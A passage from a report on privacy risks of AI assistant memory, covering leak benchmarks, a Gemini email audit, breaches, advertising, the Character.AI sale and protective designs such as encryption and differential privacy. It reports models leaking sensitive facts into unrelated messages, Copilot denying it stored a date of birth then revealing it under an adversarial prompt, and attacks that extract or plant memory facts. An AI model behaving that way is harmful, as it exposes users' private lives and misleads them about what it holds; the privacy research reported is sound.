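*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models put such facts in messages where they didn't belong. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 facts each and had eight models write messages for them, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. The models wrote each message five times, with access to all the person's facts. A typical message needed about seven of the facts, while about 84 clearly did not belong in it. GPT-5 labelled the facts in the role of three people with strict, moderate and relaxed views on privacy, and the researchers scored only the facts on which all three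 agreed.

A fact counted as leaked if it ever appeared in full in a message where it didn't belong. GPT-4o leaked 15% of the facts, GPT-5 25%, Claude Sonnet 4 44% and Qwen3 32B 69%. The leaks included a withheld bonus in a message to a hospital's emergency intake desk, a tenant's temporary loss of a nursing licence in a message to a landlord, and an applicant's weight loss in a loan application.

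These percentages build up over many messages, and the risk in any single message is much lower. With one version of each message, GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Similarly, if a model has a 1% chance of revealing Robin's pregnancy in each message where it doesn't belong, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 such messages is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

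As Mireshghallah and colleagues filled the memory with more facts that a task didn't call for, GPT-5's leaks rose steadily, and it used the necessary facts no more often. An entry can therefore do harm in conversations where it has no use. Telling GPT-5 to share as little as possible reduced the leaks, but it then left out necessary facts too, much as the relevance checks described earlier did.

The models in that test are now old, and *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the test's data because many of the memories make sense only when read together and much of the published set lacks labels. Later work suggests that training can either reduce or increase leaks. In *It Takes Two* (2026), training a small Qwen model to fit its disclosures to the context cut the share of facts it leaked after 48 tasks from about 26% to under 5%. *Privacy Collapse*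 (2026) warns that training a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Emails from Gemini

Those tests used invented memories and ended once the assistant had written a draft. In an audit, Jarin and colleagues checked whether a commercial assistant would send stored facts to an outsider. They could run the test only on Gemini, because the other four assistants did not send emails on their own.

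The researchers gave Gemini the details of their two invented users in pasted documents, then prompted it in later conversations to send an email. They counted a fact as leaked only if it appeared in the email that arrived but nowhere in that conversation, so it could only have come from memory. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once. The leaked facts included a home address, a mother's maiden name, an emergency operation after a miscarriage, a family's rejection of a user who had come out as gay, and F-1 immigration status. F-1 is the usual student visa, so that status was probably Robin's. Only about 10% of identifiers such as Social Security numbers leaked.

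The 31.9% rate comes from a test of one product with two invented users. The researchers allowed adversarial prompts, on the grounds that such text can reach a user inside harmless-looking content, so the figure is not the rate for everyday email. The experiment does show that a commercial assistant can send stored information about a user's miscarriage or visa to someone who has no reason to know about it.

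Leaving out the memory entry might not have prevented the leak, because Gemini could also draw on past chats during the test. Robin would be safe from this kind of leak only if the assistant ignored the fact in both its memory and her past chats. Reading each email before it goes out would also help her, at least when the assistant names the fact outright.

### Clues in a routine reply

A message can also reveal a fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented people, ten sensitive traits (among them pregnancy, diabetes, Judaism and low income) and ten ordinary requests, such as arranging a conference hotel or a company dinner. The assistant's memory of each person contained 27 everyday statements and three records that pointed to one trait. The researchers scored only requests that the assistant could fulfil without considering the trait.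 A second model, which could not see the memory, then read the reply and guessed the person's private traits.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the trait, either by naming it or by letting the second model guess it correctly on the first try. For the guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the second model named the trait when the memory contained no sign of it. For the last two columns, the researchers also told the assistant not to overshare sensitive information.

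| Model | Named | Guessed | Named, with privacy instruction | Guessed, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2 | 59.7 | 14.7 | 33.4 |

With the privacy instruction, three of the five models almost never named a trait, but all five still gave clues. Letting GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer did not help either. For pregnancy, the clues included requests for fully cooked food, alcohol-free drinks, an aisle seat and a room near a toilet. If Robin's professor asked what Robin would like at a department dinner, a reply requesting fully cooked food and alcohol-free drinks could reveal her pregnancy before she had decided to announce it.

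Huang and colleagues then varied how the memory recorded the trait, using GPT-6.1 Sol with the privacy instruction. The second model's first guess was right in 14.0% of cases when the memory stated the trait in bare sentences, such as "The person has type 1 diabetes." It was right in 21.0% with fuller records, most of which named the trait. Removing the trait's name from those records barely changed the rate, to 20.6%. The bare sentences may have leaked less because they gave GPT-6.1 Sol fewer details to act on.

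This weakens the case for instruction entries. "Leave out alcohol and raw fish" keeps the word "pregnant" off the memory page, but an assistant that follows it would include those requests in its reply to the professor. "Describe images in words" is safer because it is irrelevant to a dinner or a hotel.

The test probably overstates how much real recipients would notice, because the researchers told the second model to look for private traits, while most people taking a restaurant booking are focused on the booking. Users may also want help that reveals a trait. Robin, who is blind, might be glad if the assistant asked a hotel for braille room numbers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the assistant make requests in less revealing terms, such as asking whether a room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication, and ask for the user's approval when a reply could still reveal a trait.

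### Breaches, shared accounts and human reviewers

Chatbot conversations have reached the public more than once. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database of more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, open to the internet. That summer, search engines listed conversations that users of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had turned into shareable links, in some cases probably to send to one friend. Forbes counted more than 370,000 from Grok.

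These incidents exposed conversations. A thief who has all of Robin's chats gains little from her memory entries except a faster way to find facts about her, and that matters less now that a model can summarise a year of chats. The entries add more risk when Robin has deleted the chats they came from, or when she shares a single conversation in which the assistant has mentioned a remembered fact.

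People who share an account may also be able to retrieve what the others have told the assistant, even after someone has tried to delete it, as Jarin and colleagues note. For a teenager who has not come out to her parents, or a woman hiding a pregnancy from a violent partner, someone who shares the account is a greater danger than a hacker. That person can question the assistant without finding the memory page. Even if the assistant refuses to answer, a different prompt may get the information. When the researchers asked Copilot directly for an invented user's date of birth, it denied storing it, then revealed it in response to an adversarial prompt. Researchers have also shown that outsiders can sometimes extract facts from a memory system or plant false ones in it.

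An instruction entry protects the user from someone who opens the memory page. Jarin and colleagues propose requiring a password or PIN for the more sensitive categories, which would protect Robin from a housemate using her unlocked laptop.

The company's staff and contractors may also read conversations. Google has long warned Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that it misled users about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. No court has ruled on the allegations.

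Memory could expose more of a user's personal information to reviewers. To judge whether a personalised reply was good, a reviewer would need to see the information the model had about the user, which might include Robin's pregnancy even when the chat was about a spreadsheet.

### Advertising

A provider can use what its assistant remembers about Robin to show her an advertisement for prams, and charge the seller for the placement, without giving the seller her name or access to the memory. But if she clicks on the advertisement, the seller can infer that she fitted the description it paid for, and can connect that to whatever she types on its website. Anyone who sees the advertisement on her screen may draw the same conclusion.

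Large AI providers have taken different positions on advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see, except in the EU, the UK and South Korea. It excluded conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026 with US users on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. It said it would choose them based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and users' earlier responses to advertisements. It also said that advertisers would not see chats or memories, and that no advertisement would appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Google said in December 2025 that it had no plans to put advertisements in the Gemini app. Jarin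 and colleagues list targeted advertising among the risks of stored facts, citing ChatGPT as an example.

Meta's list closely follows the EU's special categories, so it also omits Robin's gender, age and visa. Advertisers have uses for all three. A dishonest adviser, for example, could target a student worried about her immigration status. OpenAI's rule, as the company first described it, limits where an advertisement may appear but not which facts may be used to choose it. If Robin's old chats about pregnancy could be used, an advertisement chosen because of them could appear in a chat about recipes.

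Providers can use conversations to target ads without storing any memory entries. Jarin and colleagues had to leave Meta AI out of their audit because it dropped long-term memory while they were working, but Meta's advertising policy never depended on that feature. Memory entries do make targeting easier, and they would also make it easier for a government to search for users by attribute.

An identity entry is easier to keep out of advertising than an instruction entry. A filter for sensitive topics can easily catch "the user is pregnant", but "leave out alcohol and raw fish" looks like a food preference and could pass through. The safest rule for a provider is to use no memory entries for advertising, whatever their wording. This also fits the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, since Robin shared her facts to get better answers.

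### The sale of Character.AI

A company that makes promises about advertising and data deletion may later be sold. Users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, had confided in characters that posed as therapists and doctors. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It asked the court to let it sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

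Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids transferring personal data can sell that data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves the sale after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court. The wording of the policy therefore matters. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman. In its filing, the office also quoted the chatbot assuring a user that it would share nothing without "explicit permission". The court ordered an ombudsman to review any sale, according to a statement by the North Carolina attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

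On 16 November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition agreed to pay $10 million for Character.AI. The agreement depended on moving users' chats without asking for their consent again, and its privacy promises would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer was formed the day before it bid (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

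A week later, 42 attorneys general filed an objection on behalf of 41 states and the District of Columbia, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to minors. The data connected each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and to a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the coalition objected mainly that Character.AI had told users it would not sell their personal information. It also objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data without telling users, the states or the court.

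Character.AI held the auction on 1 December and again chose Smirks and Pangs, which now bid more than $32 million. That is about $1.50 for each US account, and the price also includes the brand, the apps and the AI models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not move. The accounts of minors who gave a false age would presumably move with those of adults.

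The new terms resolve the most serious objection, but it is unclear how far they resolve the others. Character.AI says the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards, but users could not enforce that commitment unless the court included it in the order approving the sale. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

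State privacy laws offer limited protection. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, but its definition of a sale, like those in many similar state laws, excludes data transferred in a bankruptcy or takeover. A user who chose an assistant for its privacy policy may therefore later find that her data belongs to a company she has never heard of.

A buyer who gets the whole platform, including the chats, would gain little from also getting the memory entries. But memory entries are easier to leave out of a sale than chats. Character.AI could exclude minors because it had a record of each account's age, and a company that stores identity entries separately could erase them all before handing over the rest. The new owner could then rebuild many of them from the chats, unless the sale order forbade it.

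## Temporary, on-device and encrypted memory

If an assistant leaves a fact out of memory, others can still get it wherever the chat log keeps it. A warrant for Robin's chats, for example, would reveal her pregnancy even without a memory entry. Most of the arguments against storing identity attributes, whether they concern lawsuits, warrants, thefts or company sales, depend on the assumption that nobody can get a fact left out of memory. Each therefore counts against a memory entry only to the extent that the entry makes the fact easier to get.

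### What one entry adds to 400 chats

That extent is the added exposure, and it differs from reader to reader. For any one reader, it is the difference between two probabilities:

added exposure = P(reader learns the fact from the log and the entry) − P(reader learns the fact from the log alone)

Suppose Robin has had 400 chats with ChatGPT and mentioned her pregnancy in one of them. The system also saved the line "the user is pregnant", and that line stays until she deletes it.

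ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, so the chat and the memory entry would normally last equally long. If Robin deletes the chat but forgets to delete the entry on the memory page, the entry becomes the main record of the pregnancy. On an assistant that deletes chats after 18 months, as Gemini does by default, an entry with no end date would outlast the chat even if Robin deleted nothing.

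A memory entry adds more exposure when the reader has less of the chat log. A lawyer with all 400 chats can search for "pregnant" in seconds, so the entry adds almost nothing. A lawyer with a random 20 of the 400 has only a 5% chance of holding the chat that mentions the pregnancy, but would certainly learn of it from the memory page. If the assistant used the entry to bring up the pregnancy in ten later chats, the 20 chats alone would have a more than 40% chance of revealing it.

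The provider holds both the chat and the memory entry under Robin's account, so anyone with the account details can connect either one to her. The entry states that the user is pregnant, while "What can I take for a cold while pregnant?" might be a question on behalf of a sister. Once the company has separated both from her account, the chat may still mention her town or her midwife, but the one-line entry contains nothing that identifies her.

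The tradeoff is different for Robin's blindness. Without memory, she would have to say "I'm blind" in every conversation that involves a chart, and the log would contain it a hundred times. A memory entry would add little information for anyone who can already read that log. An entry adds the most when she has mentioned a fact only once, but the assistant usually has less need to remember such facts.

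A person who receives an email from the assistant never sees the log, so nearly all the user's exposure to that person comes from what the assistant carries over from earlier conversations.

### Temporary and incognito chats

A temporary chat adds nothing to long-term memory, and the provider deletes its log of the conversation after a fixed period.

| Mode | Normal period | What can extend it |
|---|---|---|
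| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days | A legal duty to keep it, or the user saving the chat |
| Claude incognito chat | 30 days | A safety flag, or an Enterprise customer's own setting |
| Gemini temporary chat | 72 hours | Possibly a human review |
| Meta AI Incognito Chat | Until the session ends | Nothing that Meta mentions |

Temporary chat modes differ in what stored information the assistant can use. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, users choose between "Personalized" and "Unpersonalized" before the first message and can't change the setting afterwards. Only a personalized chat can use existing memories. In an incognito chat, Claude ignores existing memory but can still read the personal preferences in the user's profile, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. A user could therefore write "describe images in words" there and have it apply.

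A user can also undo the protection of a temporary chat in ChatGPT by saving it, which turns it into a regular chat that may then feed memory. Claude does not allow this. If Robin uses a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to an outside service, that service may keep it for longer than 30 days. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, employers can also access incognito chats, because the account owners' data exports include them.

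Safety exceptions allow companies to keep chats for longer than the normal periods. Anthropic deletes incognito chats on its business plans within 30 days unless it has flagged them as breaking its rules. A 2025 version of its policy let it keep flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Google keeps chats that its reviewers have read for up to three years. Reviewers may read temporary chats for safety purposes, and Google states no exemption for these chats from the three-year rule.

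Robin has to know in advance that a conversation will be sensitive, which makes this option less useful. People often mention a pregnancy halfway through a question about something else, when it's too late to switch.

ChatGPT's locked chats, which OpenAI released in October 2026, solve a narrower problem. They hide the conversations a user chooses from the history, pinned chats and search, as McNeal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's latest feature will keep your chats shielded from prying eyes*. This helps Robin keep a conversation from a housemate, but it doesn't remove any memories OpenAI saved before she locked the chat. If she later unlocks the chat permanently, OpenAI may use the whole conversation to add to its memories of her.

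### Entries that expire

An expiry date on a stored fact limits how long anyone can access it, provided that the chat containing it expires too. The drawback is that the assistant also forgets things the user still needs.

Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026), in *Opal*, measured how much deleting old data reduces retrieval accuracy in a memory system that searches a person's emails, messages, documents and meetings. Using three years of generated data for invented people, they compared a version that deleted everything after about a year with one that kept it all. The version with expiry retrieved the right answer for 51.7% of questions, against 56.2% for the other. The loss was fairly small given that two thirds of the data was discarded, partly because the researchers based the questions on studies showing that people mostly look for recent things.

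Identity attributes don't follow that pattern, since Robin will still be blind in ten years. Opal has an option that suits her better, which postpones an item's deletion each time it is used. An entry on her blindness would be renewed every time she uploaded a chart, while a fact she mentioned once would disappear. The researchers switched this option off for the three-year test, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The option would work badly for pregnancy, because an assistant that consulted the entry every day would keep renewing it past the birth, so deleting the entry on a set calendar date is better there.

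### Memory on the user's device

A provider can keep the memory page on the user's phone or laptop and have the device send the relevant lines with each request. The company then has no stored entries to search, sell or hand over. After Google moved Location History onto users' devices, it could no longer answer geofence warrants.

Kaviani and colleagues reject on-device storage for their purposes because a personal archive soon outgrows a phone, the archive can be lost with the phone, and people expect the same memory on every device they own. Size is not a problem for identity attributes, since Robin's five facts would fit in a text message. The other two objections do apply, though a user who lost five short entries could retype them in a minute.

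The larger weakness of on-device memory is that the model usually runs on the company's servers, so the device has to send "the user is blind" with every request that needs it. If the company logs full requests, it can end up with hundreds of copies of the fact and no single entry for the user to delete. On-device memory reduces exposure only if the company also keeps these facts out of its logs. Running the model on the device avoids the problem, but a phone can run only a much smaller model than a data centre can.

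### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment lets a company's server work on data that the company can't read. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses and blocks everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. This protected area is often called an enclave.

A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's app asks the server to show which program is running inside the enclave.
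2. The hardware answers with a statement signed with the chip maker's key, and the app checks it against the program it expects.
3. The app opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, and sends the request.
4. The program decrypts the request, runs the model, and returns an encrypted reply.

Google introduced such a system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promises the same privacy assurances that people expect from on-device processing. According to InfoQ (2025), the system relies on an AMD-based enclave and Google's own AI chips. Apple has a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, which it is extending to servers run by Google Cloud.

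Memory makes this harder. Enclaves are small and expensive, so the company has to keep most of the data on ordinary disks outside them. Even if that data is encrypted, the server might fetch the same record every time Robin asks about medicines, and the pattern would reveal something about her. Kaviani and colleagues describe two solutions. Google has announced a memory that loads the user's whole store into the enclave for each request, so an observer can't tell which record it needed. Opal instead uses oblivious RAM, which reads and rewrites a fixed number of encrypted blocks for every request, so that all requests look alike from outside.

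In their test, with a year of data per person, Opal answered a question in 2.27 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds for Opal without protection and 4.56 for their version of the load-everything design. For a million users, they estimate that servers and storage would cost $1.72 per person per year for Opal and $32.07 for loading everything. Opal found the right answer for 57.3% of questions, compared with 52.2% for Graphiti, an unprotected memory system.

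Almost all of that cost comes from years of emails and messages. A store of only identity entries would be so small that loading all of it every time would cost almost nothing, so expense is a poor reason for a provider not to encrypt them.

In Opal, the user's devices hold the secret key, so a court or a thief could get only encrypted data from the provider. A user who loses every device and has no backup of the key would also lose the memory. The security proof assumes that no attacker gets inside the enclave, but Kaviani and colleagues list published attacks that do, including some that time the processor's operations and others that tap the connection between the processor and its memory chips. Newer hardware makes these attacks harder but doesn't rule them out.

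### End-to-end encrypted assistants

In a messaging app, end-to-end encryption means only the sender and the recipient can read a message. A message to an assistant goes to a model on a server, which has to decrypt the message to answer it. When companies call an assistant end-to-end encrypted, they therefore mean that the encryption ends inside sealed hardware.

Meta launched the largest of these, Incognito Chat, in May 2026, for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and leaves no history to reopen. Robin could ask about her pregnancy there with little risk that anyone would get the record later, but she would have to explain her blindness each time. The assistant also declines or redirects some questions, according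 to Quartz (2026).

Users have to trust that the sealed program is the one Meta describes. Meta says outsiders can check this through public logs hosted by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that when the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of those logs in May, 30 had never moved past their starting state and 10 had not been set up. This suggests that the means of checking was not yet working, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

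The browser company Brave added end-to-end encrypted chats to its assistant, Leo, in October (K, 2026, *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats*). The system combines sealed hardware with a relay that separates the user's internet address from the message. It covers one small open model, so users give up the strongest models for this privacy.

The four large assistants don't appear to encrypt ordinary memory in a way that stops their providers from reading it. OpenAI encrypts content in transit and on its disks, which protects against a stolen disk, but OpenAI can still read it. Its roadmap includes encryption on the user's device that would keep conversations from OpenAI. *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (Axios, August 2025) reported that the company might begin with temporary chats. More than a year later, OpenAI may still keep a copy of those chats for 30 days,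 according to its help page.

### Hiding an attribute from whoever reads the replies

Encryption protects Robin's memory from people who try to read it, but they can still learn about Robin from the assistant's answers. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a meal-planning app that asks a user's assistant for dinner ideas. The app can't open the memory or ask about diabetes, but after enough suggestions that avoid sugar, it can work out the diagnosis.

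Their system applies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one piece of data from a system's output. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes a fixed, public menu of answering styles, called views, for each area such as food or money. "Give blood-sugar-conscious advice" could be one, and each menu includes a generic view.
2. When the app asks a question, a trusted program reads the relevant entries and scores each view from 0 to 1 for how well it fits.
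3. The program draws a view at random, with better-fitting views more likely. The model that writes the reply sees only the view, never the entries.
4. Each draw has a privacy cost, ε, which the program adds to a running total for every attribute those entries might reveal. If a draw would take a total above its cap, B, the program uses the generic view instead.

In step 3, the chance of drawing a view with score u is proportional to e<sup>εu/2Δ</sup>, where Δ is the most that changing the attribute could change any score.

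To state the guarantee, let M be Robin's memory, and let M′ be the same memory with different contents in every entry that might reveal her pregnancy. Let T be the app's whole conversation with the assistant and O any set of conversations that could occur. Then

Pr[T ∈ O | M] ≤ e<sup>B</sup> × Pr[T ∈ O | M′]

and the same holds with M and M′ exchanged. In words, whatever the app sees, it was at most e<sup>B</sup> times as likely to see it if Robin is pregnant as if she is not. The limit holds however cleverly the app chooses its questions.

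The researchers mostly used a cap of 2, which means the odds can grow by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. An app that starts out 1% sure that Robin is pregnant can end up at most 6.9% sure. With a cap of 8, the same app could in principle end up 97% sure.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 320 pairs of invented memories. The memories in each pair were the same except that one pointed to diabetes, pregnancy, severe debt or a recent job loss. Small open models then answered 16 questions using each memory. A classifier tried to tell the two sets of replies apart, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their personalisation from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B. A detection score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than guessing.

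| What the model received | Detection | Personalisation that fitted the user | Personalisation with no basis in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic view only | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 |
| The memory entries | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 |
| The best-fitting view, without random choice | 0.754 | 0.597 | 0.047 |
| DP-MemView, cap of 2 | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 |

DP-MemView hid the attribute almost completely and personalised nearly as well as a model that read the entries. The last two rows show the effect of the random choice more directly, because both used the same menu and the same limit on use. Random choice lowered fitting personalisation from 0.597 to 0.506 and more than doubled baseless personalisation. Overall quality scores were the same. The researchers wrote both the menu and the scoring rules, which probably favoured the two rows that used the menu.

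The settings explain the loss of accuracy. With a cap of 2 and a privacy loss of two thirds per draw, if the program had to choose between two views equally relevant to a question, one that fit the user's memory perfectly and one that didn't fit at all, it would choose the right one 58% of the time.

Those settings also allow only three personalised draws per attribute before the assistant switches to the generic view. That limit might be tolerable for a meal-planning app that doesn't need to know about a pregnancy, but it would be useless for Robin's charts, because the assistant would stop describing them after the third. The guarantee covers only the entries that the designer has marked as possible clues. If the designer marked Robin's clinic appointments but missed a note that she now wants her fish fully cooked, the app could still infer her pregnancy from that note.

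### Which reader each design stops

The table shows who could learn of Robin's pregnancy under each design, if the design works as intended and the litigant can demand from Robin anything she can open herself.

| Design | Civil litigant | Government with a warrant | Thief | Recipient of the assistant's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entry and chat log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary chat | Until the company deletes it | Until the company deletes it | Until the company deletes it | Only from messages written in that chat |
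| Entry and chat that both expire | Until expiry | Until expiry | Until expiry | Until expiry |
| Entry on the device, with no copy in the logs | Yes, from Robin | Yes, from her device | Only with her device | Yes |
| Sealed hardware, with the key on her device | Yes, from Robin | Yes, from her device | Only with her device | Yes |
| Sealed chat that saves nothing | Not after the session | Not after the session | Not after the session | Only from messages written in that chat |
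| DP-MemView | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak clues at most |

Moving an entry to the user's device or encrypting it mainly protects it from people who would try to get it from the company. It doesn't stop the father's lawyer in the custody case, because Robin must be able to open the memory to use it, and a court can order her to open it. It also doesn't stop the assistant from mentioning the pregnancy in an email to her landlord, since the model has to read the fact to use it. DP-MemView has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its trusted program holds all the entries in readable form, so it offers less protection against people who go to the company.

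A designer could combine these protections by encrypting entries on the server and limiting what outside apps receive. No combination protects a fact from every reader while keeping it fully useful, but storing an instruction such as "describe images in words", rather than the attribute behind it, leaves less to protect.

### Court orders, seized phones and safety monitoring

The May 2025 order in the copyright case required OpenAI to keep temporary chats beyond 30 days, showing that a court can override a company's retention period. The period still has value, because an order can't bring back chats the company has already deleted. If a similar order arrived, Google would have about three days of Gemini's temporary chats to preserve, and OpenAI up to 30 days of ChatGPT's.

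Police can seize a phone, and a memory page on it would be as easy to read as the ChatGPT conversations in the vandalism case. But they have to single out a person before they can take that person's phone, whereas they could ask a company for every user whose stored memory mentions a pregnancy. On-device storage therefore mainly protects people who are not already suspects.

The hardest objection to answer is that these designs hinder safety monitoring. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an AI system when its company can't see what users asked. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used an assistant that kept chats hidden from the company and saved none of them, OpenAI would have had no chats to act on, and the families would have none to use in court. Robin would also have no chat record to use as evidence if such an assistant gave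 her dangerous advice about a medicine.

Companies are handling this differently. OpenAI plans to have automated systems check encrypted chats for danger and pass only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. This would require a way to send conversations out of the encrypted area, so users would have to trust the systems to identify serious cases correctly. Anthropic has increased how much it keeps, and since June 2026 has retained everything users send to its most capable models, and the models' replies, for 30 days on every platform that offers them.

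This objection applies much more to chats than to memory entries. Monitoring looks for people who plan violence or cyberattacks, and an entry saying that the user is blind doesn't help with that. A company could keep chats readable for 30 days and encrypt identity entries with a key that only the user's devices have. It would have to remove those entries from the copy of each request that it saves for monitoring, and the assistant would have to avoid repeating them in its replies, because the readable log would keep those too.

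## Five attributes decided one by one

Expiry dates and encryption limit who can get a stored fact and for how long, but a designer still has to decide which facts to store. Robin's five facts need separate decisions, because the answers to these questions differ from one to the next:

1. How often does the assistant give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the fact, and how bad is that answer?
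2. Does Robin still need the assistant to know it after the conversation ends?
3. Would an instruction entry do the same job?
4. Who could harm her with it?
5. How soon does it go out of date?
6. Did she ask the assistant to keep it?

The questions about need and instructions come from the necessity test. For each fact, the designer can store the label as an identity entry, store an instruction, keep the fact for one conversation, or have the assistant ask again when the fact matters. The choices below are defaults that Robin could overrule.

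### Pronouns: store an instruction

The assistant needs Robin's pronouns only when it writes about her, which might happen ten times a year. A wrong "he" in her conference biography is a small error unless it reaches the organisers. Her pronouns are unlikely to change, so a stored entry would stay accurate for years.

If the assistant stored the label "the user is a woman", it would also see that label in conversations about pay, where an explicit note about identity can change an answer that should stay the same. Storing "In text about Robin, use she" would give it the right pronoun with less of that risk. The instruction still reveals her gender, but her classmates and her bank already know it. Robin mentioned her pronouns without asking the assistant to keep them, so it should offer to save the instruction the first time it writes about her.

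The best argument against storing the instruction is that asking ten times a year is little trouble, while the record could reveal a transgender woman's gender to a family that doesn't know. For her, asking again is better. The assistant can't tell whether a user is in her position, which is another reason to ask before saving.

### Blindness: store the label

Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people about online forums and AI assistants for *Finding the Signal in the Noise*. Seven complained that they had to describe their setup again in every session. One always had to begin with "I'm using JAWS 2024 on Windows with Chrome" (JAWS is a screen reader). When another forgot to mention Windows, the assistant gave instructions for a Mac. A sighted user can see at once that a button doesn't exist, but a blind user may have to search the whole screen by ear.

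Storing the label does not guarantee better answers. Some participants told the assistant they were blind and still got instructions like "click the green button". In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), a man standing outside a building said he was blind and asked what he could mention to his driver, and ChatGPT suggested pillars or columns. An instruction such as "name each button and give its keyboard shortcut" leaves less to the model's judgement than the label does.

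But no short list of instructions covers every task. *Sighted by Default* (2025) uses the term "sighted-default bias" for assistants' assumption that users can see, and lists long-winded answers among its effects. An instruction such as "Describe images in words" could make answers even longer. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 11 blind people customised a tool that answers questions about images. The replies they heard were typically ten times as long as what they had typed, and one participant adjusted the tool's descriptions to focus on finding a snack box.

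The label "blind" lets the model work out needs that the list omits, and a list long enough to be useful would reveal her blindness anyway. The label will not go out of date, and the people most likely to use it against her, such as the father's lawyer, probably know already. The assistant should therefore offer to store the label, together with her screen reader and the device she uses it on. The device matters because six of the people Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed found details from old chats in new answers, such as steps for Apple's screen reader in a reply about JAWS.

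The strongest objection to storing the label is that the instructions provide most of the benefit, while the label might narrow the careers the assistant suggests to Robin. If a test showed that the label narrowed them, storing only the instructions would be better.

### Pregnancy: ask again

Pregnancy matters in few conversations, but a wrong answer can cause serious harm. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analyzed 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A model rated the safety of the answers. In 5,657 conversations, the users had revealed relevant facts in earlier chats, and the model rated these again with a profile of those facts. About a quarter of the conversations it had first rated low-risk became high-risk. Fitness advice changed most, from 28 to 38% high-risk without the profile to 55 to 68%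 with it, depending on the country. Because the rater was a model and these users' conversations were riskier than average even without the profile, the direction of the change is more reliable than the percentages.

The high-risk conversations the researchers examined are weaker evidence for storing health facts than they may seem, because the user had usually disclosed the important fact already, in that chat or an earlier one. ChatGPT used the fact to adjust its tone and content but didn't add a warning. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which a chatbot answered a question about sciatica in pregnancy without considering that the pain might be early labour.

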